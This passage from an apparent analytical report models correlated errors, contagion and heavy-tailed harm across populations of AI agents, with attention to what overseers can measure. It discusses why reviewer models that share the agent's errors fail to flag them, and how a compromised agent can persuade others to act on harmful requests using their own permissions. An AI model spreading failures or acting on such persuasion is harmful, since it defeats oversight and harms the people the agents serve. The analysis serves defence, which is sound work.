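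*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmark tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often.

The 60% figure needs a baseline. If a question has four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones agree a third of the time. Agreement is higher when one wrong answer is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects for chance agreement, using each model's error rate and how often other models give the same wrong answer to that question.

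*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applies a similar correction to GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models in the study missed six of them. When a GPT and a Claude model were both wrong, their confidence scores tended to be high, at about 0.85 and 0.78. But the two had both missed only 12 questions, and the excess of identical wrong answers was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint.

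A larger study asks what an overseer gains by pairing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They were interested in false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim, because a reviewer that makes the same mistake as the agent under review raises no alarm. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

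false agreement = e₁e₂ + ρ × √( e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂) )

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the overlap due to correlation.

Using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the gain is so small, and why a pair of reviewers benefits more from accuracy than from variety. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

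In a large population the chance overlap matters less and the correlation matters more. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of the average over K agents is

variance of average = σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ) / K )

where σ² is the variance for one agent. As K grows, this stops falling at ρσ², which is what 1/ρ independent agents would give. At ρ = 0.36 that is about 2.8 agents, and at ρ = 0.26 it is about 3.8. A thousand reviewers with a correlation of 0.26 would steady the average no more than four independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that points the same way: a panel of nine leading models used as judges carries about two votes' worth of independent information.

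Even so, an overseer cannot infer tail harm from a correlation. Take two large populations in which each agent has a 10% chance of failing in a year and the failures of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1. In the first population, 9% of agents fail in most years, but all agents fail in about 1.1% of years. In the second, 0.5% of agents fail in half of all years and 19.5% fail in the other half. The 95% CVaR is 29% of agents in the first population and 19.5% in the second. The 99% CVaR is 100% in the first and 19.5% in the second.

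The benchmark studies are therefore of limited use to an overseer, because they measure everyday mistakes on test questions, whereas tail harm depends on how often something breaks many models in the same period. Two models may share half their factual errors but have separate update schedules, or share few errors but run in the same data centre. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an operator may have seen at most one population-wide failure in its history.

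An overseer can measure part of the ordinary shared error without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", when exactly one is true. If both models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about one of them. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text outputs were false, and the check could certify that at least 11% were false. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which are the errors that a careful pair of models is most likely to share.

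### Failures that spread from agent to agent

Contagion can occur even between agents that run on different models. When an agent fails or an attacker compromises it, the failure can spread to other agents through shared credentials, tools or files. Suppose each agent has such links to c others on average, and a failure crosses each link with probability q. A failing agent then passes its failure to an average of β = c × q other agents, a number called the branching ratio.

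Starting from one agent, the failure reaches β others on average, then β², then β³. If β is below 1, the expected total is

1 + β + β² + … = 1 / (1 − β)

At β = 1 the sum becomes infinite, which marks the threshold.

Above the threshold, a failure can reach a fixed share S of even a very large population. To find S, consider an agent that escapes. No infected agent may have passed the failure to it. In a large random network, the number of links that would have done so follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events, with mean βS. The probability of zero such links is exp(−βS). Since the share that escapes is also 1 − S,

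S = 1 − exp(−βS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. A positive solution exists only when β is greater than 1. That solution is 31% of the population at β = 1.2, 64% at β = 1.6, and about 80% at β = 2.

Even above the threshold, some failures don't become outbreaks. At β = 2, about 20% die out after reaching a few agents, and the rest reach about 80% of the population. The average is 63%, which matches neither outcome. Contagion above the threshold is therefore much like a common shock that starts in one agent. It raises mean harm, because agents fail that would otherwise have been fine, and it raises tail harm even more.

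Below the threshold, the tail still grows faster than the mean. If each failing agent passes its failure to a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean β, cascade size has mean 1/(1 − β) and variance β/(1 − β)³.

| Branching ratio | Median cascade | Mean cascade | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 900 | 30 |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the mean cascade size five times as large and the standard deviation 15 times as large, but the typical cascade hardly changes. Even at β = 0.9, 41% of failures never leave the first agent, so an overseer who looked at a few incidents could easily conclude that contagion was not a problem. Near the threshold, small errors in measuring β also have a large effect on the estimated mean. If the estimate is 0.9 but could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the mean cascade could be anywhere from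 about 7 to 20 agents.

Cascades below the threshold average out when many start independently. If about 100 unrelated failures start each year at β = 0.9, they bring down 1,000 agents on average, with a standard deviation of about 316, or 32% of the average. With 10,000 starting failures, the average is 100,000 and the standard deviation is about 3,160, or 3%. In a large population with many small accidents, contagion below the threshold therefore mostly raises the mean of the yearly total. Above the threshold, it also produces a tail that does not shrink as the population grows.

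### Segmentation, and how persuasion gets around it

An overseer can reduce β by making the failure less likely to cross a link. Using different models may do this, because an exploit written for one often fails on another. The overseer can instead cut links. Nagaraj and Lee show that if the population is divided into m equal, isolated segments, an outbreak that begins in one reaches at most S/m of the population. At β = 2, this caps an outbreak at 40% with two segments, 20% with four and 5% with 16.

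The S/m figure assumes that each agent has as many links as before, all now inside its segment. If the overseer cuts the links between segments and nobody replaces them, each agent keeps only 1/m of its links on average. Dividing the population in two then lowers β from 2 to 1, and large outbreaks disappear. The real effect depends on whether agents that lose a partner in another department find a new one in their own.

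The cap also applies separately to each starting point. An accident usually starts in one place, but an attacker who breaks into several segments at once causes the sum of their outbreaks, and one who reaches all m causes the original 80%. Cutting links also does not protect against a common shock. If all 16 segments install the same faulty update on the same night, they fail together. Segmentation worked in the report's opening example because it separated the updates.

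Persuasion between agents is harder to contain. A compromised agent can send another agent a message that makes a harmful request look authorised. The recipient then carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions, so there is no exploit for a security team to find. Nagaraj and Lee treat these messages as a second network. If each agent can address d others on average, and a recipient acts on a bad request with probability a, then

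β = c·q + d·a

Suppose the technical links contribute 0.8. An auditor who checked only credentials and tools would find the population safely below the threshold. If messages contribute another 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the population. If messages contribute 0.8, the total is 1.6 and an outbreak can reach 64%.

Dividing the technical network does not help if the messages alone have a branching ratio above 1. If messages contribute 2, for example, an outbreak could reach 80% of the population however many segments the technical network has. The overseer has to divide both networks or make persuasion less likely to work. Agents could check whether an instruction came from the person they work for, and a request from another agent could carry none of that person's permissions.

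Adding the two contributions assumes that an agent persuaded to act can also spread the failure through technical links. If it can pass on only the message, the threshold depends on the larger contribution, and contributions of 0.8 and 0.4 would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the additive assumption usually fits shared workspaces, where the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. They also suspect that a persuasive message works on many different models because it exploits the task, not the software, but they report no measurements of this.

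There is little evidence on the size of β. Hammond and colleagues report that falsehoods and bias can spread through networks of AI systems, so the channel exists. Estimating β would require logs that trace each failure back to the agent it came from. An overseer who runs all the agents could collect these logs, at least for messages.

### Agents that respond to one another

Agents can also affect each other without passing on any fault. A pricing agent may cut prices because others are cutting, or a reviewer may approve more readily because other reviewers approve. Nagaraj and Lee represent this with a number λ, the share of other agents' average harm that an agent adds to its own. At λ = 0 the agents ignore each other. Averaging over the population gives

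average harm = (common shock + own mishaps) + λ × average harm

and solving for average harm gives

average harm = (common shock + own mishaps) / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5, mutual influence doubles the harm in every period, so it doubles the mean, the CVaR and the worst case. With the earlier values for the common shock, λ = 0.6 raises the mean from 0.18 to 0.45 and the 95% CVaR from 0.75 to 1.875. Reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts both figures by 43%, so an intervention that weakens the influence reduces harm by the same proportion whichever target the overseer chooses.

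Without a common shock, this kind of influence produces no tail. If the agents have only independent mishaps, average harm in a large population settles at 0.15/(1 − 0.6) = 0.375, which is higher than before but just as predictable.

That result depends on the formula's linear response, which, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, rules out thresholds. The result would be different if agents had a strong tendency to follow the majority. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment that placed GPT, Claude and Llama models in groups of different sizes, and notes that agents who prefer the majority view can reach a consensus even with no information about which choice is better. If a thousand such agents had to choose between a safe supplier and a fraudulent one, with opinion almost evenly split at first, they could all end up with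 the same supplier, and which one would depend on chance. On average, half the agents would be defrauded, but in any one run it would be nearly all or nearly none. The agents' influence on each other creates this tail even though its strength stays constant.

### Influence that rises under stress

Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising result concerns agents that share no model, prompt or tool. Suppose λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time, while the agents' own mishaps still average 0.15 and remain independent. Average harm is 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under stress. Across both conditions, the mean is 0.173 and the 95% CVaR is 0.292.

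| Source of harm | Mean | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Own mishaps only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| With constant influence, λ = 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| With a common shock | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| With a common shock and constant influence, λ = 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.875 |
| With influence that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress | 0.173 | 0.292 |

Compared with a constant λ of 0.1, letting λ rise under stress adds only 0.006 to the mean but 0.125 to the CVaR. Running each agent on a different model would not remove the extra tail harm, because the shared environment would still put all the agents under the same stress, and they would all start to rely on each other at the same time.

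The better intervention again depends on the target. Preventing the rise in λ would lower the mean by 0.006 and the CVaR by 0.125. Reducing the agents' own mishaps by 10% would lower the mean by 0.017 and the CVaR by 0.029. An overseer minimising mean harm would therefore reduce mishaps, while one minimising CVaR would change how agents respond to each other under stress.

Separating the agents into groups that do not interact reduces the gap between tail harm and average harm, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the gap between CVaR and the mean falls from about 0.12 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. This reduction also requires the groups to face independent stresses, whereas a market panic or a widespread internet outage would affect all of them at once.

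### Whether AI agents herd

The best evidence on how strongly agents influence each other comes from a trading game. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models as traders to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 financial professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the history of trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader herds when it ignores its private signal to follow the trend.

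Averaged over four models, the AI traders followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their signals and traded on other information in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the AI traders did this, they went against the trend, so they were not herding.

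The averages hide large differences between models, which Hansen and Lee's 2026 version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* reports individually. In the version of the game with the 61% average, Llama 3 followed its signals 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, below the human figure of 46%. Much of the shortfall came from caution, as these models often acted on one signal and declined to trade on the other.

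Instructions made a larger difference than the choice of model. In the other version of the game, prices adjust slowly to new information, so a trader can sometimes profit by following the crowd. When Hansen and Lee gave some agents guidance on how to maximise profit, as a bank might, the share of decisions that followed the private signal fell from 97% to 19%. Herding would have been profitable in 82% of decisions, and the agents herded profitably in 47%, which is more than half of their opportunities. Nagaraj and Lee, who cite the 2025 version of the paper, say the guided agents left most such opportunities unused, which no longer fits the newer figures.

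λ is therefore partly something the operator chooses. A firm can deploy agents that barely react to each other, and a competitor can turn the same models into herders by asking for higher profits.

Presentation also affected the agents' decisions. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the agents followed their signals 99% of the time. When the colours were reversed, that rate fell to 51%, even though the probabilities were stated just as clearly, and a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, such as buying on bad news. Nagaraj and Lee take this as a sign that agents can be open to persuasion. It is indirect evidence at best, because a confusing label is very different from a message written by a compromised agent.

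The stress result assumes that influence increases when conditions get worse, which the experiment does not test. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture and suggest testing it by rerunning the trading game with less time to decide, conflicting signals, or a heavier penalty for being wrong alone. If λ did not change, the extra tail would disappear and only the constant multiplier would remain.

There are two further reasons not to take the low herding rates as reassurance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Hansen and Lee caution that later ones may behave differently. Hansen and Lee also define herding narrowly, as imitation, and leave aside the risk that comes from a shared model. A thousand copies of one model that receive the same news may all sell in the same minute without looking at each other's trades. Each copy would be classed as rational in the experiment, and the price would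 still collapse. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes herding among agents that trade electricity on a smart grid as a possible source of market volatility, but this is a constructed scenario, not a measurement.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

When harm rises across many agents at once, the overseer's remedy depends on which mechanism is responsible. Staggering updates limits a common shock, such as a faulty update, and cutting message links limits persuasion, but neither measure addresses the other problem. Using several models helps with common shocks, and with contagion if exploits do not transfer between models, but not with influence that rises under stress.

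Nagaraj and Lee warn that total harm does not reveal what caused it, because a hidden common factor, contagion and mutual influence can all make the total jump by the same amount. They recommend deliberately varying the connections between agents. An overseer could, for instance, block messages between agents in a randomly chosen half of the groups for a month. If harm rises equally in both halves, messages are not the cause, and a shared model or environment is more likely. If harm rises only where messages are allowed, the agents are either spreading the failure or reacting to one another. An incident report that records only the date and total loss cannot distinguish these two, but logs of which agent failed first can help.

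## What incident records show about heavy tails

Shared models and contagion can give the harm from a population of AI agents a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are common enough to account for much of the total. How heavy the tail is determines how much the choice between average and tail harm matters, and whether average harm can be estimated from past incidents at all. Public records of AI incidents are too poor to show how heavy the tail is, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as cyber security and banking.

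### The tail index

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If θ is the smallest harm that counts as an event, the probability that an event's harm X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (θ / x)^a, for x ≥ θ

The exponent a is the tail index. Of the incidents that exceed a given level of harm, one in 1,000 exceeds ten times that level when a = 3, one in 100 when a = 2, and about one in 16 when a = 1.2.

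When a is above 1, mean harm per event is aθ/(a − 1), and the worst fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/a) of all harm.

| Tail index a | Share of harm from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 5% | 95% CVaR as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 61% | 12 |

These figures describe single events. If events are independent, a year's total has the same tail index, because an extremely large total nearly always comes from one extremely large event.

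Suppose one intervention halves the harm from the worst 5% of events, and another that costs the same halves the harm from all the rest. At a = 3, the first lowers mean harm by 7% and the second by 43%. At a = 1.2, the first lowers it by 30% and the second by 20%. Most of the mean harm then comes from the worst 5% of events, so even an overseer who cares only about the average should choose the first intervention.

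When a ≤ 1, the mean and the CVaR are infinite, but VaR remains finite. Real harm is always finite, but Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that infinite-mean models fit many real records better than the alternatives, and that capping losses to get a finite mean can give unstable or misleading answers.

For example, suppose events start at 1,000 dollars and a = 0.7. If no event can cost more than a billion dollars, the mean is about 208,000 dollars. If the cap is a trillion dollars, the mean is about 1.67 million, or eight times as much, even though the past losses could be identical in both cases. An overseer who wants to minimise mean harm would therefore have to estimate the worst case first.

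When the tail index a is below 1, spreading risk can also backfire. The Lévy distribution, with a = 0.5, is an extreme case: the average of ten independent Lévy losses has the same distribution as ten times a single loss. Splitting a population into ten independent groups, each with a tenth of the exposure, would therefore raise every VaR tenfold, because there would be ten chances of an extreme event and any one could exceed all the other losses combined. A low enough cap on each group's harm, such as a spending limit, restores the benefit of splitting, at least for the largest losses.

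### Why the average of a record is usually too low

The invented population from the opening example has a mean harm of 14 million dollars a year, but 82% of ten-year records would contain no common failure and would average 10 million. The other 18% would average at least 30 million. These errors cancel out across many records, but an overseer has only one, which will probably understate the mean.

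When the tail is heavy, estimates of average harm improve only slowly as the record gets longer. At a tail exponent of a = 1.2, the worst 1 in 1,500 events account for 30% of mean harm, and a record of 1,500 events has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The recorded average can therefore look stable for years and then jump when such an event occurs.

The tail index itself is also hard to estimate. Chen and Wang describe the standard method, the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest losses:

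a ≈ 1 / (average of ln(Xⱼ / Xₖ) over the k largest losses)

Here Xₖ is the smallest of the k losses. Analysts often set k at 1% to 5% of the record, and the standard error is roughly a/√k. With 1,500 events, k is at most 75. If the true index were 1.2, a 95% interval would run from about 0.93 to 1.47, so the analyst could not tell whether the mean was finite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) makes the general point that nobody can be certain a real dataset came from an infinite-mean model, even if such a model fits best.

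### The public databases of AI incidents

All of this assumes a record with an accurate loss for every event. The AI databases have nothing of the kind.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection built mainly from news articles that volunteers submit and editors check. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Just 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Its core fields, listed in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), include the date, the deployer and the harmed parties, but not the size of the loss. Contributors and editors fill in the optional fields for the type of harm inconsistently.

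The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to incidents from the same database, so it is not an independent sample. Its export of 10 June 2026 contains 1,498 incidents.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident). It uses language models to sort news stories in four-day windows, so later coverage of an incident can enter the monitor as a new one. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

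Only the MIT tracker's ratings come close to a measure of severity. Each incident has 30 ratings, each from 0 to 5. They cover ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm inferred from the description.

The ratings are ordinal, so they show that a 5 is worse than a 4 but not by how much. On direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. If each step up the scale meant ten times the loss, the total loss from those ten would be about 86 times that from the 1,166. If each step meant twice the loss, the 1,166 would account for about 7 times as much as the ten. The ratings are therefore compatible with either a very heavy tail or a very light one.

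*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed these 1,498 incidents without assigning sizes to the steps between ratings. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally a total is divided, and a Lorenz zonoid extends it to several quantities at once, here the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. In this analysis, environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated.

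The "concentration" here is in how incidents are spread across the rating levels, not in losses, so it is not evidence of heavy tails. Environmental harm scored 0.4612 on one of the two main indices. The score would be 0.4619 if every incident had the same rating on all three pathways, so nearly all the incidents must share one environmental rating. That rating is low, because environmental harm also came last on a separate measure of how far the ratings lean towards the severe end. Environmental harm therefore ranked highest for concentration even though these incidents hardly ever caused it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high concentration score does not by itself indicate greater severity.

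### Is there a measured tail for AI losses?

The closest thing to a fitted tail describes the severity of wrong answers rather than the size of losses. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scored the severity of each error from 0 to 4, where 4 means a confident fabrication. For 17 of the models, the best-fitting curve fell more slowly than an exponential one. None was best fitted by a pure power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution.

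Wang's results show that models with the same error rate can have different tails. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but in the upper part of the severity scale, the number of errors fell by a factor of about 4.5 per point for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. As Wang acknowledges, a scale that stops at 4 cannot reveal a power-law tail. A fabricated court ruling also gets the same score whether it embarrasses one lawyer or bankrupts a company.

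The evidence on losses is only indirect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy, and the period they cover too short, for strong conclusions.

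Trout and colleagues also see signs that the largest losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had caused it to lose contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the tail risks.

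A growing maximum is weak evidence that the tail is getting thicker, because the largest of many events tends to be bigger than the largest of a few. For a tail with index a, doubling the number of events multiplies the typical maximum by 2^(1/a), or about 1.8 at a = 1.2, even if the tail stays the same. A few well-known cases are not enough to distinguish this effect from a real change in the index.

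The heavy tail in AI agents' losses is therefore inferred from how agents fail together and from other fields, rather than measured.

### Incidents with one agent and incidents with many

An overseer of many agents also needs to know how many agents each incident involved. The MIT tracker's seven broad domains, such as malicious actors, misinformation, and system failures, do not separate incidents by the number of agents. Most of the familiar cases, including Air Canada's chatbot, involve one system that gave bad output to one person or about one company.

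A tail fitted to such cases would not describe a population of agents, whose tail depends mostly on how many fail at once, as in the opening example. News-based databases are particularly bad at recording that number because an entry usually corresponds to a story. If a faulty update harmed a thousand customers, editors could file one large incident or a thousand small ones, and the choice would change the tail index. Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for self-harm cases. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which a language model judged to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two entries, both based on general reports, accounted for almost all of those conversations.

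In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers in many industries at once. Trout and colleagues put the US losses at tens of billions of dollars and compare the outage with a possible failure at one of the three companies whose models underlie more than 80% of AI deployments. The outage did not involve AI agents, so it is evidence that shared software can cause many systems to fail at once, but not of how often shared models will do so.

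The faulty update on the affected machines showed that their failures had a common cause. Timing alone would not have shown this, because unrelated failures also cluster. If 23 independent outages happen on random days in a year, there is about an even chance that at least two fall on the same day. An analyst who merged outages just because they were close in time would record large events that never happened and overestimate how heavy the tail is.

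### Tail indices in neighbouring fields

Chen and Wang collect tail indices from earlier studies of other kinds of loss, including these:

| Kind of loss | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Detected fraud in companies | 0.65 |
| Bank operational losses | 0.7–1.2 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |

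Operational losses are a bank's losses from causes such as fraud, human error and broken systems. Six of the eight business lines in the banking study had an index below 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. The evidence is more uniform for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that most Hill estimates implied an infinite mean, regardless of business sector or type of incident.

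Market losses have much thinner tails than operational losses. Chen and Wang note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean and lack only a finite fourth or fifth moment, which puts their tail index at around 3 to 5. CVaR entered banking as a measure of such market losses, but it may have no finite value for operational losses.

Decentralised finance may be the closest comparison to AI agents that handle money, because programs on a blockchain hold and transfer funds without a person approving each step. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) studied technical exploits of these programs and attributed about 80% of the losses to fewer than 50 incidents. It reports a power-law exponent of about 1.33 and presents a test result of p < 0.001 as confirmation. In a standard goodness-of-fit test, however, such a low value means the losses probably did not follow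 the fitted curve. The exponent therefore deserves little trust, although the losses were still concentrated in a small number of incidents.

There are good reasons to expect harm from AI agents to resemble losses in these fields. An agent that pays a fraudulent invoice or deletes a database causes what a bank would call an operational loss, and attackers can exploit agents in much the same way as other software. Several agents can also fail together in much the same way that cyber attacks spread, through shared software and stolen credentials.

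The analogy is a weaker guide to the size of the tail. The bank and cyber figures pool firms of very different sizes, and a mixture of small and large firms can have a heavy tail even if no single firm does. An overseer of one population faces only that population's losses, which may have a lighter tail. Agents can also have hard limits on what they spend or delete, which cap the tail, whereas nobody can limit the size of an earthquake.

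Estimating a tail index from a decade of cyber losses also requires assuming that the tail did not change over that time. But Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that coding agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, and more capable agents can probably also do more damage in a single failure. The comparison with other fields is a good reason to plan for an index near or below 1, but it doesn't justify using 0.65 in a model as though someone had measured it for agents.

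### Reporting bias at both ends

Small harms rarely reach the databases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from company figures and surveys that about 4 million US conversations in 2025 included a chatbot response that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had the 12 entries mentioned above.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so those reports can be used to check incident records directly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the regulator received reports of between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays of up to six months did not make it significant.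 The database was therefore incomplete, and changes in its monthly counts gave almost no indication of when collisions were rising or falling.

If journalists ignored only harms below some threshold, the missing reports would not bias the estimated tail index, because the Hill estimator uses only the largest losses. But the estimate will be too low if the chance of a report keeps rising with the size of the harm. If that chance doubles whenever harm grows tenfold, the recorded losses have an index about 0.3 lower than the true one, for as long as the pattern holds. A true index of 1.2 would look like 0.9, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite.

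Incident databases also miss some of the largest harms. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to overlook slow and diffuse harm, such as that caused by a credit-scoring model that penalises whole postcodes for years, even when the total is large. Companies may have reasons not to disclose a failure, and governments may suppress incidents connected with terrorism. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report catastrophic-scale incidents to the state but does not require anyone to publish the reports.

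Analysts' definitions can also exclude the largest losses. The study of decentralised finance left out more than 70 billion dollars in losses from failures such as those of Terra and FTX, because an emergency override could not have stopped them. This exclusion suits a study of overrides, but the resulting index is of little use for judging the worst that can happen in the sector.

A tail looks lighter than it is when records omit large losses, and heavier when larger losses are more likely to be reported. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for AI incidents, so an analyst cannot know whether to adjust a fitted tail index up or down.

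### Estimating losses without records

Where records are missing, an overseer can ask experts to estimate the losses from events that have not happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a procedure for doing this for catastrophic harm from AI, based on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from fictional attacks. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the time, amount of explosive and wind direction.

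In this procedure, one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it occurs. The organisers add the result, and any real events that have happened in the meantime, to their estimate of total risk. They then publish the story and the numbers and start again with a new story.

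The expected yearly loss from one type of event is its frequency multiplied by its mean loss. An analyst who relies only on past events leaves out every scenario that has not happened yet. Suppose a scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost 10 billion dollars, which is an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year. If an analyst had a 20% chance of thinking of it, their estimate would be too low by 80 million dollars a year on average.

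Separating the groups guards against the opposite mistake, which is to think a remote danger likely because a story makes it vivid. The story's author is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Underwriters who did not write it are freer to give it a probability close to zero.

Carpenter and colleagues treat the underwriters' errors as random and zero on average, but experts who have never seen an event of this kind may all be wrong in the same direction, and they will have no claims to check their estimates against. No version of the procedure can price a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. The model also assumes a finite mean loss. If the true tail index is 1 or less, multiplying frequency by mean loss gives no usable number, and the underwriters would have to state a cap or a range of quantiles instead.

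Carpenter and colleagues offer a method but no estimates of AI losses, so the invented population is used here to illustrate what an overseer might learn from it. Suppose the underwriters agree that a common failure would add 200 million dollars, but their estimates of its yearly probability range from 0.5% to 5%. Across that range, mean harm runs from 11 to 20 million dollars and the 95% CVaR from 30 to 210 million, while the worst case stays at 210 million. The disagreement is a minor problem for an overseer who targets the average, a serious one for an overseer who targets the tail, and irrelevant to one who targets the worst case.

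## Estimating and training against tail harm in current agents

Incident records are too sparse to show how heavy the tail is. An overseer can test agents before deployment as many times as the budget allows, but few of the test runs fall in the tail. Separately, an agent trained to do well on average can become more dangerous in its worst cases. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address both problems, nearly always with one agent at a time.

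### How little of a test reaches the tail

A test of 1,000 runs provides 1,000 observations for estimating mean harm, but only 50 for the 95% CVaR and 10 for the 99% CVaR. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for the resulting error. With n runs, the standard error of an estimated CVaR is approximately

standard error = SD of max(X, VaR) / ((1 − τ) × √n)

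where SD is the standard deviation. Taking the maximum replaces every harm below VaR with VaR itself, so variation among ordinary runs drops out. The division by 1 − τ then multiplies the error by 20 at the 95% level and by 100 at the 99% level.

Suppose harm per run follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, which is light compared with cyber or operational losses. A test of 1,000 runs then has these errors:

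| Measure | Observations used | Standard error, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,000 | 2% |
| 95% CVaR | 50 | 9% |
| 99% CVaR | 10 | 21% |

Estimating the 99% CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about 130,000 runs. If the tail index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the formula gives no usable error. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that harm has an upper limit, which is reasonable for the toxicity ratings they have in mind but less so for financial losses.

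The formula also assumes that the test has sampled the tail adequately. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, about 90% of 1,000-run tests will never produce it. In those tests, the estimated CVaR and its standard error will both be too low.

Chen and colleagues also describe a more cautious method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the observed and true shares of runs below any given level of harm. At 99% confidence, the margin for n runs is √(ln 200 / 2n), or about five percentage points for 1,000 runs. That is as wide as the whole 5% tail, so the only safe upper bound on the 95% CVaR is the largest possible harm. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point takes about 26,500 runs.

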